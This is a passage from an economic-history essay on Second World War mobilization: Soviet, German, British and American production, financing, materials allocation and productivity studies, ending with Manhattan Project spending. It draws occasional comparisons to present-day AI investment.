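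Weapons built early can be outdated by the time they are needed, as can computer chips. Soviet industry built more than 25,000 combat aircraft between 1930 and 1940, and many were obsolete when the war came. The factories and trained workers kept their value much better than the aircraft did.

### Income, distance and imports

Rich countries generally mobilized faster than poor ones. In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) measured how much the government or military share of output rose in each country's first full year of war, using eight countries from the First World War and six from the Second. After adjusting for distance from the fighting and for the Soviet command economy, he found that countries with twice the prewar income per person had a rise about 19 percentage points larger. Income, distance and the Soviet command economy together explained about four-fifths of the differences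 between countries.

That result depends heavily on one case, and fourteen observations are too few to settle the matter. The variable for the command economy applies only to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, so it accounts for whatever income and distance don't explain there. Without it, the remaining variables explain only 43 percent of the differences, and the apparent effect of income could be due to chance.

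Still, the mechanism is plausible. A rich country produces more beyond what its people need to survive, and fewer of its workers have to stay on the farms. In poor countries, peasant families sold food to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. When the factories switched to weapons, there was little to buy, so the peasants kept their food and the cities went hungry. Russia's war effort collapsed this way in 1917.

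Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms partly to prevent a repetition. Collective farming had helped cause a famine in the early 1930s and remained very inefficient. In the Second World War, the state fed soldiers and war workers first and left the peasants with the remainder. Soviet prewar income per person was only about a third of the American level, yet the share of Soviet output going to the war rose by about 32 percentage points more than Harrison's other variables would predict.

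Distance from the front limited mobilization less than historians once thought. It held back Canada, Australia and the United States in the First World War, but in the Second the United States mobilized vigorously from across two oceans. Mobilization stayed low in Italy and Japan through 1943, even as the war came closer to them, and Italy never diverted more than 23 percent of its output to the war. Harrison attributes this to lost imports, since both countries depended on foreign fuel and raw materials that the Allied blockade cut off.

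Britain depended on imports too, and the historian David Edgerton, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, counts this as a strength. Britain could buy food, oil and steel abroad and put the workers who would have produced them into uniform or into arms factories. Lend-Lease allowed it to cut exports, which freed more workers, and by 1944 Lend-Lease supplies added more than 15 percent to what the British economy produced. Britain paid Argentina, India and other suppliers in pounds that it expected them to hold until after the war, so the payments worked as a kind of loan to Britain. A country that imports its AI chips is in a similar position to Britain's as long as the chips keep arriving, but it would be in Italy's or Japan's position if they stopped.

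### The argument about Germany

German weapons output barely changed between 1940 and 1941, although the military share of national output rose from 40 to 52 percent. Weapons output then nearly tripled by 1944. For decades, the usual explanation was that Germany had been only half-mobilized until Albert Speer became armaments minister in 1942.

The idea goes back to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945, whose economists, including John Kenneth Galbraith, found that German war production had been surprisingly low and concluded that Hitler's government had chosen to keep it low. One of them, Burton Klein, later described a "prosperous civilian economy" in the first years of the war. In 1965 the historian Alan Milward built this into a theory of the "Blitzkrieg economy", in which Germany planned short campaigns that needed few weapons and changed course only when its army got stuck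 in the Soviet Union. Other historians added that Hitler feared unrest if living standards fell.

Richard Overy, whose chapter on the dispute appears in Broadberry and Harrison's volume, rejects nearly all of this. In May 1939, before the war began, 28 percent of German manufacturing workers were filling military orders. Military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938–39 to 56 billion in 1940–41. By 1942, consumption per person had fallen 25 percent from its 1938 level in Germany, compared with 13 percent in Britain. These figures and Harrison's shares largely contradict the idea of a peacelike economy. Harrison described German industry as full of untouched reserves in his 1988 article, but ten years later he accepted that the civilian economy had mobilized early.

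Historians still disagree about why so much spending produced so few weapons. Overy and Rolf-Dieter Müller blame poor organisation. In their account, rival agencies competed for resources, the armed forces kept changing designs, and officers preferred specialist workshops to mass production. On this view, output rose after 1942 because the government finally used its resources well.

The economic historian Adam Tooze, and Budrass, Scherner and Streb in a study of the aircraft industry, argue that productivity in Germany's war industries had been growing steadily since 1939, with no sudden break under Speer. Germany had invested heavily in new plants in the late 1930s and in 1940–41, and managers and workers improved with practice. Tooze also stresses shortages of raw materials. Overy answers that Germany had more steel, coal and aluminium than Britain and still made fewer of almost every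 major weapon between 1939 and 1942.

Overy takes a side in this dispute, and the evidence he cites is weaker than he suggests. By Goldsmith's estimates, Germany made far more munitions than Britain in 1940 and almost as many in 1941 and 1942. Britain did produce as much from a smaller economy, but comparing output levels cannot show why German output grew later, because either poor organisation or new factories not yet at full speed could have kept it low before then.

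Germany's military spending may have bought few weapons partly because so much of it went to soldiers, which would have limited weapons purchases however well the factories ran. According to Harrison's 1988 article, Britain spent about four pounds on munitions for every pound of soldiers' pay in 1940, while Germany spent about one mark for every mark. Between 1939 and 1943, the share of German workers in uniform rose from 4 to 23 percent. The share in engineering, metals, chemicals and related industries stayed at 14 percent, although many of those workers moved from civilian to military products.

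If Overy is right, a country attempting a rapid build-up can greatly increase output from its existing factories within two years by managing them better. If his critics are right, the German surge of 1943 and 1944 was the delayed result of investment made several years earlier, and no minister could have sped it up much.

### What civilians gave up

Households lost less than the military shares might suggest, especially in countries whose economies grew. Private consumption in Britain fell from 79 percent of GDP in 1938 to 52 percent in 1943, but because GDP had grown by 27 percent, the volume of consumption fell by only about a sixth. Rationing spread the loss. The government had 50 million ration books ready when it declared war, and by the spring of 1945 rationing covered about half of what consumers spent on goods.

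Historians disagree about whether American consumption rose or fell during the war. According to Harrison's 1988 article, it rose. In the official figures, consumption per person was the same in 1944 as in 1941. Fishback, following the economic historian Robert Higgs, argues that those figures miss a decline. Factories stopped making cars and most other durable goods, builders stopped putting up ordinary houses, and the quality of many remaining goods fell. With prices adjusted for such changes, Americans consumed less per person throughout the war than they had in 1940. They also worked longer hours, with the average week in manufacturing rising from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944.

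German families lived increasingly on bread and potatoes and could rarely buy clothes or shoes. The 25 percent fall in consumption probably overstates the loss somewhat, since the army was by then feeding and clothing millions of men who had previously bought their own food and clothes. Germany also shifted much of the burden onto the countries it occupied, taking 30 to 40 percent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. By 1944 it held 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers. Net imports, mostly from conquered territory, rose from 1 percent of German national income in 1939 to 17 percent in 1942.

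Soviet civilians lost the most by far, and millions of people died of hunger. By 1943 shops and markets were selling little more than a third of their prewar volume. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, estimates that living standards at their lowest were about 40 percent below their already low prewar level.

### How governments paid

A government at war needs workers and steel more than it needs money, and it can order both directly. But war workers earn wages while shops have less to sell, so prices rise if people try to spend those wages. In 1939 the economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "inflationary gap" for the difference between what people wanted to spend and what the economy could supply. He proposed closing it with higher taxes, some of which the government would repay after the war.

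Britain raised its tax on excess profits to 100 percent in 1940 and made many more workers pay income tax. Even so, taxes covered only 35 percent of government spending that year. Long-term borrowing financed about 65 percent of the wartime deficit, short-term borrowing 30 percent and newly created money about 6 percent. Prices rose by around half between 1939 and 1945. They had doubled in the First World War, when the government started rationing and planning much later.

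The United States relied on the same mixture. Its top income tax rate reached 90 percent, and the number of households paying income tax rose sixfold, eventually including some poor families. The federal deficit still reached 27.5 percent of GDP in 1943, and the national debt was 105 percent of GDP at the end of the war. Inflation was about 5 percent a year according to official figures, and 9 percent according to alternative estimates that try to allow for price controls and declines in the quality of goods.

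Soviet planners allocated goods directly and arranged the financing afterward. They raised income taxes and sold bonds that workers could hardly refuse. Between 1942 and 1945, ordinary revenue still fell short of spending by about 20 percent of output, and the stock of money tripled. Price controls kept prices in state shops from doubling. The extra money flowed to the farmers' markets, where prices rose tenfold, and the average public-sector wage bought about half as much in 1945 as it had before the war.

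All these methods depended on people accepting that the sacrifice was necessary and temporary. They also left large debts. As a share of GDP, the outside money that the five big technology companies might need in 2028 would be roughly a ninth of the American deficit of 1943.

### The Soviet crisis of 1942

In 1942 the Soviet Union put more of its output into the war than it could sustain for long. The German advance had taken farms, mines and factories, and the government had moved whole arms plants east by rail. The relocated plants were producing weapons at a growing rate, but the rest of the economy was collapsing. Steel and fuel production fell as steeply as the output of consumer goods, and arms factories needed both steel and fuel, along with electricity, railways and food for their workers.

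Harrison's 2005 chapter describes two minimum levels of spending: what the army needed to replace its losses of men and equipment, and what the civilian economy needed to feed the population and replace worn-out machines and buildings. He thinks it plausible that Soviet output in 1942 could not cover both. The army grew anyway, so the population and the stock of capital shrank.

Soviet leaders had seen the danger by the winter of 1941, but for most of the following year they could do little more than rush resources to whichever sector was closest to failure. The victory at Stalingrad, a partial recovery of output and larger shipments of Allied aid eased the pressure. Planners then put more into steel, power and transport. By November 1942 they had limited how many workers the army could take.

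Harrison judged in a 1988 article that the Soviet Union probably could not have kept up its 1942 mobilization for more than a year, and that it had to ease the burden on its own output in 1943 to stay in the war. The home-financed war effort fell from 66 percent of net output in 1942 to 58 percent in 1943 and 52 percent in 1944. Total resources used for the war hardly changed between 1942 and 1943, because Allied supplies made up the difference. Harrison's later work halves the estimate of Allied aid, to about 5 percent of Soviet output in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. Subtracting these figures from the shares in the first table gives a home-financed share of about 56, 51 and 43 percent, which still declines each year.

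The Soviet military's share of output fell from 61 percent in 1942 to 53 percent in 1944, yet the military received about 15 percent more resources because the economy had recovered. The output left for everything else rose by about 60 percent. A country in a long contest can therefore devote more resources to it with a smaller share of output, if the output this frees goes into repairing and expanding productive capacity.

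A war economy can also fail because people stop cooperating with it. In Harrison's model, each citizen chooses between working for the war effort and looking after themselves, for example by stealing food or leaving a post, depending partly on whether they expect their side to win. The Soviet Union came close to collapsing this way, and Harrison finds it remarkable that it did not, since tsarist Russia had collapsed under a lighter German attack.

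Germany reached its own limit in 1944, when the army began conscripting workers from the arms factories that supplied it. Britain avoided this problem because Churchill capped the army at two million men in March 1941, a limit he later raised slightly. At peak mobilization, Britain had roughly one worker in the defence industries and two in civilian work for each person in uniform. Harrison judges that recruiting more would have left either the soldiers without weapons or the workers without necessities. With that balance and imports worth about a tenth of its income, Britain kept its military share between 52 and 55 percent for four years.

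## What slowed American war production, and what sped it up?

The United States had more workers and materials than Britain, but a series of shortages slowed its war production between 1940 and 1944. Machine tools and factory space ran short first, then copper, steel and aluminium, and finally workers in a few crowded places.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had done barely 5 percent of its real defence spending of 1940 to 1945, according to Field (2025) in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. Factories had completed about one in twelve of the 300,000 aircraft they would build in those years.

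Prewar planning served the United States better in placing ordnance contracts than in running the whole war economy. According to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, army planners had surveyed 30,000 firms that supplied 70,000 kinds of item by 1940, and more than 90 percent of the ordnance contracts that the services later negotiated went to surveyed firms. The 1939 version of the planners' program for the whole economy was only 18 pages long and assumed that mobilization would begin on the day war was declared. Instead, the country spent two years half-mobilized.

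Roosevelt dropped the plan, partly because it gave so much power to military officers and partly because unions and farm groups opposed it. He set up a series of civilian agencies instead, usually without the authority to overrule the army, the navy or one another. He did not give a single office the power to settle their disputes until May 1943.

### Machine tools and factory space

Machine tools are the lathes, presses, drills and milling machines that cut and shape metal parts. Every new arms plant needed them, and the firms that made them needed more of them to expand, much as chip factories today depend on a few makers of specialised equipment. Industrialists sent by federal officials to survey defence plants in 1941 found that machine tools were the most serious shortage. They were almost the only goods the government rationed before Pearl Harbor.

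American firms made about $200 million worth of machine tools in 1939 and about $1.3 billion in 1942. Output then fell, because by 1943 most of the new plants had their equipment. The tool industry therefore took about three years to catch up with demand. The shortage of machine tools was one of the earliest limits on production and one of the first to end.

Building factory space also took time. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, found that spending on new buildings added working floor space about nine months later. A plant needed in the summer of 1942 therefore had to be under way by the autumn of 1941, before the United States entered the war.

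Aircraft production shows how much depended on those early starts. In May 1940 Roosevelt asked industry to prepare to build 50,000 planes a year. American factories built about 6,000 that year and 19,000 in 1941. Nobody had told Roosevelt's advisers which kinds of plane he wanted or how many of each. Tank designs were also still changing. Without a final design for the product, manufacturers can build a factory but cannot order most of its tools.

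### Who paid for the factories

Many companies did not want to build arms plants with their own money. They had expanded for the First World War and suffered when the orders stopped, and in 1940 they expected the same to happen again. Civilian customers were also returning after ten years of depression.

Congress first offered firms a tax concession for building defence plants. A firm that spent $10 million on a plant with a useful life of twenty years would ordinarily deduct $500,000 a year from its taxable profits. Under a law passed in 1940, it could deduct the whole cost over five years, or $2 million a year, while war orders kept its profits high. This suited companies that expected to use the plant in peacetime, but did little for a company that would have no use for a bomber factory after the war.

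In those cases the government owned the plants. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lender, created a subsidiary called the Defense Plant Corporation. The army or navy would propose a plant and a company to run it. The Defense Plant Corporation paid for the land, building and machinery, kept the title, and leased everything to the company, often for a nominal rent such as a dollar a year. The company produced weapons under ordinary military contracts and usually had an option to buy the plant when the war ended. The corporation spent about $7 billion on some two thousand projects.

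The Defense Plant Corporation's arrangement resembles Meta's Hyperion lease, except that Meta must cover part of the loss if demand disappears. The corporation bore that loss itself, so it could build factories whether or not anyone would want them after the war.

Public ownership quickly added a great deal of capacity. Field estimates that government-owned plant increased the capital stock of American manufacturing by 8 percent in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944.

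Some of the money was wasted. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward, who complained that the government helped build factories that had no chance of getting the raw materials they needed. Another historian, Harold Vatter, found locomotive plants making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants making aircraft, which led to a truck shortage. Once money was no longer an obstacle, the services no longer had to choose between projects, and the new plants competed with weapons production for steel and construction workers.

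### Converting the car industry

The United States also had an enormous engineering industry, though it was making cars. Carmakers directly employed more than 500,000 people, and their suppliers and dealers employed millions more. The industry used 18 percent of the country's steel in 1939, 80 percent of its rubber and over a tenth of its copper and aluminium.

Conversion to war production started late. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, the New Deal economist in charge of price controls and civilian supply, ordered cuts in car production. Officials at a rival agency, many of them businessmen on leave from industry, objected, and Roosevelt took that power away from Henderson in August. Carmakers agreed only to modest reductions. They were having their best year since 1929, and they argued that little of their equipment could make weapons. Officials also feared that workers would sit idle between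 the last car and the first military order.

After Pearl Harbor ended the argument, the government banned sales of new cars from 1 January 1942, and production stopped in February, about seven months after Henderson's order. Dealers still had 520,000 unsold cars, which people could buy during the war only with a special permit.

According to the economic historian Alexander Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), the manufacturers underestimated how much of their equipment they could convert. A lathe or a large press can make tank parts once workers fit it with new cutting tools and fixtures. Dies that stamp one particular car door have no other use, and the companies had many of them melted down along with half-finished cars. Engineers, foremen and supplier networks also moved to war work.

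Carmakers made about a fifth of American munitions, according to Gropman, but their share varied widely by product. They supplied all of the army's trucks, 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts, and 56 percent of the country's aircraft engines. They also made 36 percent of the country's propellers and about 9 percent of its complete aircraft. Their share was largest for vehicles and engines and smallest for large airframes, which had little in common with cars.

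Ford tried to close that gap at its Willow Run plant near Detroit by building the B-24, a four-engined bomber, on a moving line, as it built cars. Construction began in the spring of 1941, with money from the Defense Plant Corporation. The first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942. Newspapers mocked the plant as "Will It Run?", and it had completed only a few dozen bombers by the end of that year.

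Design changes caused much of the trouble. Car makers spend heavily on tools that do a single job quickly, which pays off when they make one design for a long time. But the air force kept requesting changes to the B-24 as it learned from combat, and each change could make some of those tools useless. Ford eventually refused further changes. Crews then flew new bombers straight to one of 19 modification centres, where mechanics replaced equipment that Ford's workers had just installed. The monthly production figures therefore somewhat overstate how many usable aircraft the plant delivered.

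In the spring of 1944, Willow Run completed more than 400 bombers in a month, and over the war it built nearly half of all the B-24s. But it took about three years from the start of construction to reach peak production, and most of that time came after the building was up.

### When every order was urgent

By 1942, orders for weapons far exceeded the capacity to make them. The contracts added up to more than the whole output of 1941 and set no realistic delivery dates, but every manufacturer that received one went looking for metal, tools and workers.

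The government had begun to control metals a year earlier. In March 1941 it required aluminium producers to fill defence orders ahead of civilian ones, and over the following months it placed copper, iron, steel, nickel and rubber under similar rules. In October it stopped nonessential building and banned copper from almost all civilian products. Officials lacked good figures. The military's planning board had estimated that an army of four million men would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war, but the actual requirement was nearly a million tons.

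Officials allocated scarce metal by giving each contract a priority rating. Mills had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. This works when urgent orders are a small part of the total. If copper mills can deliver 100,000 tons in a month and top-rated orders come to 20,000, the mills fill those first and sell the remaining 80,000 to everyone else.

Now suppose that procurement officers give the top rating to orders for 150,000 tons when the mills can supply only 100,000. The mills still know whom to serve first, but not which 50,000 tons to refuse. They may fill the earliest orders, leaving one contractor with copper for its shell cases but no steel for the shells, and another with steel but no copper. Neither can use the metal it has. Each officer then has a reason to ask for a still higher rating.

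Officials split the top priority class into finer grades, and in June 1942 they created a new class above it, which soon filled up too. Manufacturers hoarded materials, and plants worked in bursts as supplies came and went. Gropman reports that officials had recognised as early as the autumn of 1941 that they would have to allocate definite quantities instead of ranking orders, but they didn't have a full system for doing so until more than a year later.

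Officers also gave up nothing when they issued a rating. An army buyer who gave a high rating to a minor item got it sooner and did not see what the navy had to do without. If the army had been allocated a fixed tonnage of metal, the same buyer would have had to take the metal from another army programme.

### The feasibility dispute

The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 to direct industry, also had to work out whether factories could meet all the production targets together. That month Roosevelt had called for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, as well as tens of thousands of tanks. He and the service chiefs based these targets on what they thought would win the war.

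The economist Robert Nathan chaired the board's planning committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had led the development of American national income statistics, did much of its analysis. Kuznets started with the largest total output he thought the economy could reach, subtracted what civilians and essential industries would need, and checked the remainder against the supply of metals, factories and workers. By late summer 1942 he had concluded that the economy could not meet the military programme. The programme for 1943 came to about $93 billion of munitions and war construction, including work left over from 1942, but the board thought the economy could deliver about $75 billion.

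Kuznets argued that a target set a quarter too high would reduce the output of finished weapons. Manufacturers would begin more tanks and ships than they could complete, and steel would go into half-built hulls or into factories that then had no metal to work with. Nathan and Kuznets wanted the military to cut its programme and extend its schedule. They also proposed a council in which military, economic and political leaders would decide strategy and production together.

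General Brehon Somervell, who ran supply for the army, rejected the analysis in September and thought it should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He argued that estimates of national output had shifted repeatedly, and that the gap between the programme and the forecast was too small to justify a change of strategy. He also thought high targets were useful because manufacturers might produce more if the government asked for more, and he did not want economists and politicians deciding what the army needed.

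The board debated the programme in October, and its chairman, Donald Nelson, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it exceeded what industry could produce. In November the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. Most of the reduction came from equipment for the ground army. Aircraft remained among the highest priorities, as did urgent needs such as escort ships and synthetic rubber.

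Nathan and Kuznets had underestimated American industry before. Ilzetzki notes that they had judged Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 aircraft to be beyond the country's capacity, and that factories built about twice that number in 1944, though that was four years after he set the goal. In 1942 they were estimating what industry could do in the next fifteen months, and that year's results supported them, since factories delivered about 48,000 aircraft instead of the 60,000 Roosevelt had asked for. Their method was better at predicting when industry would reach a given level of output than at predicting how high output would eventually go.

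### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Even with a smaller programme, the board still had to decide who would get steel. On 2 November 1942 it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced a scheme in which thousands of manufacturers at every level had applied directly to Washington. Under the old scheme, officials could see that a pump maker wanted steel but could not easily tell whether the pumps were for destroyers or dairies.

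The new plan covered steel, copper and aluminium, and it ran in a cycle of three months:

1. Each manufacturer drew up a bill of materials, a list of how much of each metal it needed to make one unit of its product. Subcontractors passed their lists up to the main contractor.
2. The main contractors added their own needs and sent the totals to the agency that was buying the weapon.
3. Each of these agencies, which included the army, the navy, the Maritime Commission, Lend-Lease and an office for civilian supply, submitted one claim for each metal.
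4. A committee of the War Production Board compared the claims with the metal that mills would produce in the quarter, and decided how much each agency would get.
5. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, which kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their subcontractors. A mill could sell only to a buyer that held an allotment.

An invented example shows what this achieved. Suppose the navy wants 1,000 landing craft in a quarter, and each takes 30 tons of steel, of which the shipyard uses 20, the engine maker 6 and the pump maker 4. The navy claims 30,000 tons, but the committee can spare only 24,000, so the navy orders 800 craft. The shipyard gets 16,000 tons, the engine maker 4,800 and the pump maker 3,200. Each firm cuts back by a fifth, and the navy receives 800 complete landing craft. Under the ratings, it might have received 1,000 hulls and 600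 engines.

Controlling three metals was enough to steer most of the economy, because nearly every weapon, machine tool and new factory needed at least one of them. An agency that wanted more tanks had to give up something else and decide three months ahead. Once the committee had approved a programme, its metal deliveries no longer depended on a rating. The plan also replaced guesses about requirements with figures from the people who did the work, which would have exposed an error like the one about copper.

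The paperwork was enormous. Steel was divided into 23 categories and aluminium into 21, and the War Production Board grew to about 20,000 employees. The board never gained full control. It gave most of the metal to the armed services, which distributed it according to their own plans and still pushed some weapons ahead of others. Landing craft, for instance, became urgent several times between 1942 and the invasion of France in 1944.

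By all accounts the plan worked better than the ratings, and historians often credit it with putting American war production in order, but it had less effect on the speed of the build-up. It began to operate in the second quarter of 1943 and became fully effective in the third, shortly before economic mobilization peaked in November. Munitions output had already more than quadrupled in 1942, while the ratings were breaking down. Machine tools and factories ordered in 1940 and 1941 did more for that first surge. The plan reduced waste in an economy already near capacity, and introducing it earlier might have prevented much of the disorder of 1942.

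### Workers in particular places

By 1943, with metals under better control, labour had become the tightest limit in several regions. The country still had people to recruit, including many women who had not worked for pay before. But aircraft plants and shipyards were concentrated in a few places, especially on the Pacific coast, and their new workers needed housing, transport and training.

Shipbuilding had to expand the most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) counted 63,000 workers in the industry in January 1935 and 1,722,000 in December 1943, about 27 times as many. Turnover was also high, so yards had to keep training replacements just to stay the same size. In the median aircraft plant, production workers averaged nearly 50 hours a week in 1942.

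Higher pay would normally draw workers to where they are needed, but the government had frozen wages at March 1942 levels to hold down prices. Firms needed permission to raise them, and officials mostly approved increases where shortages were severe. The War Manpower Commission also classified local labour markets by how short of workers they were, and tried to steer contracts to places where workers were easier to find. In September 1943 the government introduced a special programme for the West Coast, which limited employment at less urgent firms and ranked the others by importance.

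The War Manpower Commission had been independent of the War Production Board since its creation in April 1942. Donald Nelson, who ran the board, had declined to take charge of the commission, which Gropman considers one of his most serious lapses. As a result, the board allocated metal while the commission handled labor, and a contract could bring steel to a town with no workers left to hire.

### Did urgency cut costs?

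In March 1942 the government dropped price as a criterion for awarding contracts. It had published twelve criteria in 1940, including price, and now reduced them to three: speed of delivery, keeping the best plants for the most difficult work, and choosing firms that needed the least new equipment. Many contracts for new products repaid a manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee, so a firm that cut its costs gained little except a better chance of future orders.

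Costs fell anyway for many weapons. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards built 2,699 of them in four years, the longest production run of any class of ship (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Workers built large sections away from the berths where ships are normally assembled, and they welded the plates instead of riveting them. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour needed per ship fell by 55 percent.

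Economists long treated this record as proof of learning by doing, the gain in efficiency that comes from repeating a task. Thompson, as Field reports, later attributed much of the gain to extra equipment and lower quality. More than 100 Liberty ships sank within ten years because their hulls or decks cracked, partly because of poor welds. The yards did become more efficient with practice, but by less than the labour figures suggest.

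A more general problem with such records is that the government gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so a plant might have built many aircraft because it was efficient, instead of becoming efficient by building many. Ilzetzki did find that production lines that accumulated more output had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months.

To get around this problem, Ilzetzki used the monthly reports that aircraft makers had to file with the air force. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, and he treated each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as one production line. For each line, the reports gave the floor space in use and the hours of work in the last plane delivered each month, including hours at subcontractors. He also needed changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was performing, so he used the national output of the same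 broad type of aircraft at all the other lines. When strategists wanted more bombers after Pearl Harbor, for example, bomber plants tended to receive more orders whether or not they were efficient.

He found that when demand for one line rose by 1 percent more than demand for others, its output per hour rose by about a third of a percent more within a year. Productivity measured against both labour and floor space improved by a similar amount. If the relationship held for large changes, a line that doubled its output would need about 60 percent more labour, because each hour would yield about 26 percent more.

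Productivity gains were largest at plants with the least spare capacity. Ilzetzki measured how intensively a plant used its buildings as its actual working hours divided by the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. The median plant reached 52 percent at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in peacetime. After the same rise in demand, plants that had started the war with above-average use had about a 60 percent larger gain in output per hour than the others, and twice the gain in overall productivity. Plants short of labour showed a similar advantage.

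These crowded plants moved from building aircraft almost by hand to line production, contracted out about a tenth of their working hours within six months of a rise in demand, and did more to keep workers from staying at home or quitting. Plants with spare capacity could meet a new order by adding a shift, so their managers had less reason to reorganise.

The crowded plants in Ilzetzki's study were not assigned at random, and they differed from the others. For example, they were older, though adjusting for age made the result slightly stronger. The method also compares production lines with each other, so it does not measure how much the whole industry gained. But the industry totals also suggest that productivity rose. From January 1942 to the peak, the number of aircraft produced grew about 3.5-fold, while working hours and floor space grew about 2.5-fold.

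This gives some support to Somervell's belief in high targets. Pressure led to better methods where managers were free to rearrange the work, but it could not increase the supply of copper, so it did not help plants that had stopped for lack of metal.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked at a much wider range of products. They studied how much of the fall in costs came from experience, meaning the total number of units made so far, and how much would have come with time anyway, as tools and knowledge improved everywhere. The two are hard to separate in peacetime, because output usually grows steadily and experience rises with time. They are easier to separate in wartime, because output shot up, levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, and the hours per car kept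 falling after production had dropped.

They estimated how much costs fell each time accumulated output doubled, first without allowing for time and then with it.

| What they measured | Fall per doubling, experience alone | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
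| War Department contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

About half of the fall in costs came from experience and half from time. Unit costs fell much more slowly than labour hours, partly because aircraft dominate the labour data and partly because manufacturers replaced labour with machinery, which also cost money. The contract prices are the broadest evidence but also the weakest, because the effect of experience disappears when the analysis allows each branch of the War Department its own trend over time. Results also varied greatly between products. Prices rose during the war at the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing.

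### Why productivity across manufacturing may have fallen

Field accepts that the cost of individual weapons dropped, but he argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. He measures total factor productivity, the amount of output that an industry gets from a given quantity of labour and capital together. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the growth of the inputs, weighted by their importance:

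productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

US manufacturing productivity, measured against labour and capital together, fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Output grew by 1.98 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, while labour grew by 1.94 percent and capital by 6.75 percent. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell faster during the war, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945.

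The size of the decline depends on how one counts government factories. Field's 2018 paper covered only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.9 percent a year, and found a decline of 0.55 percent a year. Including government plants gives the larger decline. Some of those plants had little use by 1948, so a critic could argue against counting them as inputs. Either way, the figure is negative and far below the 1930s trend.

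Productivity during the war years is harder to measure, as Field acknowledges, because weapons had no market price. He imagines an economy that makes only bombers. It builds B-24s at a falling cost, stops to retool, and then builds B-29s, which start out much more expensive and also become cheaper with practice. Costs fall at almost every moment, yet productivity need not be any higher at the end. Whether it is depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much, flew farther and carried more, but there were no customers choosing between the two planes whose decisions could show their relative value.

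Wartime statisticians had no good way to account for changes in munitions prices, so they assumed that prices were flat. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production is no more reliable, because by 1944 more than half of it was calculated by multiplying hours of work by an assumed improvement in productivity. Kuznets and others doubted the optimistic figures at the time.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ilzetzki compared production lines that made one model of aircraft with other lines, and Lafond and colleagues followed particular products as output accumulated. Both leave out most of the losses from starting, stopping and switching production. Field's totals include the losses from scrapped car dies, months of retooling, factories without metal and workers waiting for parts. A country that turns its industry to a new purpose bears these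 losses at the beginning, and becomes more productive through practice only if it keeps making the same thing for long enough.

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war raised American productivity permanently, because manufacturers kept what they had learned in the rush. Field replies that they had mostly learned how to build particular weapons, which the factories soon stopped building. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948.

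## How fast have crash programmes grown, from the Manhattan Project to today?

American munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942, but monthly spending on the atomic bomb later grew far faster, rising 55-fold in nineteen months, from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944. A single programme can grow at that pace because it starts near zero and needs only a small share of the economy's resources. AI also started small, but it already uses more than three times as large a share of American output as the bomb project did at its peak.

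### What the Manhattan Project spent

In August 1942 the army took over the bomb effort, which became known as the Manhattan Project. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) reproduces the project's monthly accounts from an official history. Dividing the yearly totals by GDP gives the project's share of output.

| Year | Spending | Share of US GDP |
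|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $345 million | 0.17% |
| 1944 | $939 million | 0.42% |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.27% |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.12% |

Manhattan Project spending peaked in August 1944 at a yearly rate of about 0.6 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP. It dates that peak to 1946, but the monthly accounts clearly show it was 1944.

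Manhattan Project spending rose by 0.16 percentage points of GDP in 1943 and 0.25 points in 1944, about a fifth of the rise expected for the five big American technology companies in 2026. But the project's spending grew 21-fold in 1943, while the companies' spending is roughly doubling.

The two measures diverge because the efforts started with different shares of output. An effort that takes 0.01 percent of output can grow fortyfold and still take only 0.4 percent, but one that starts at 2 percent would take 80 percent after the same growth, which is more than Germany or the Soviet Union reached at the height of the war.

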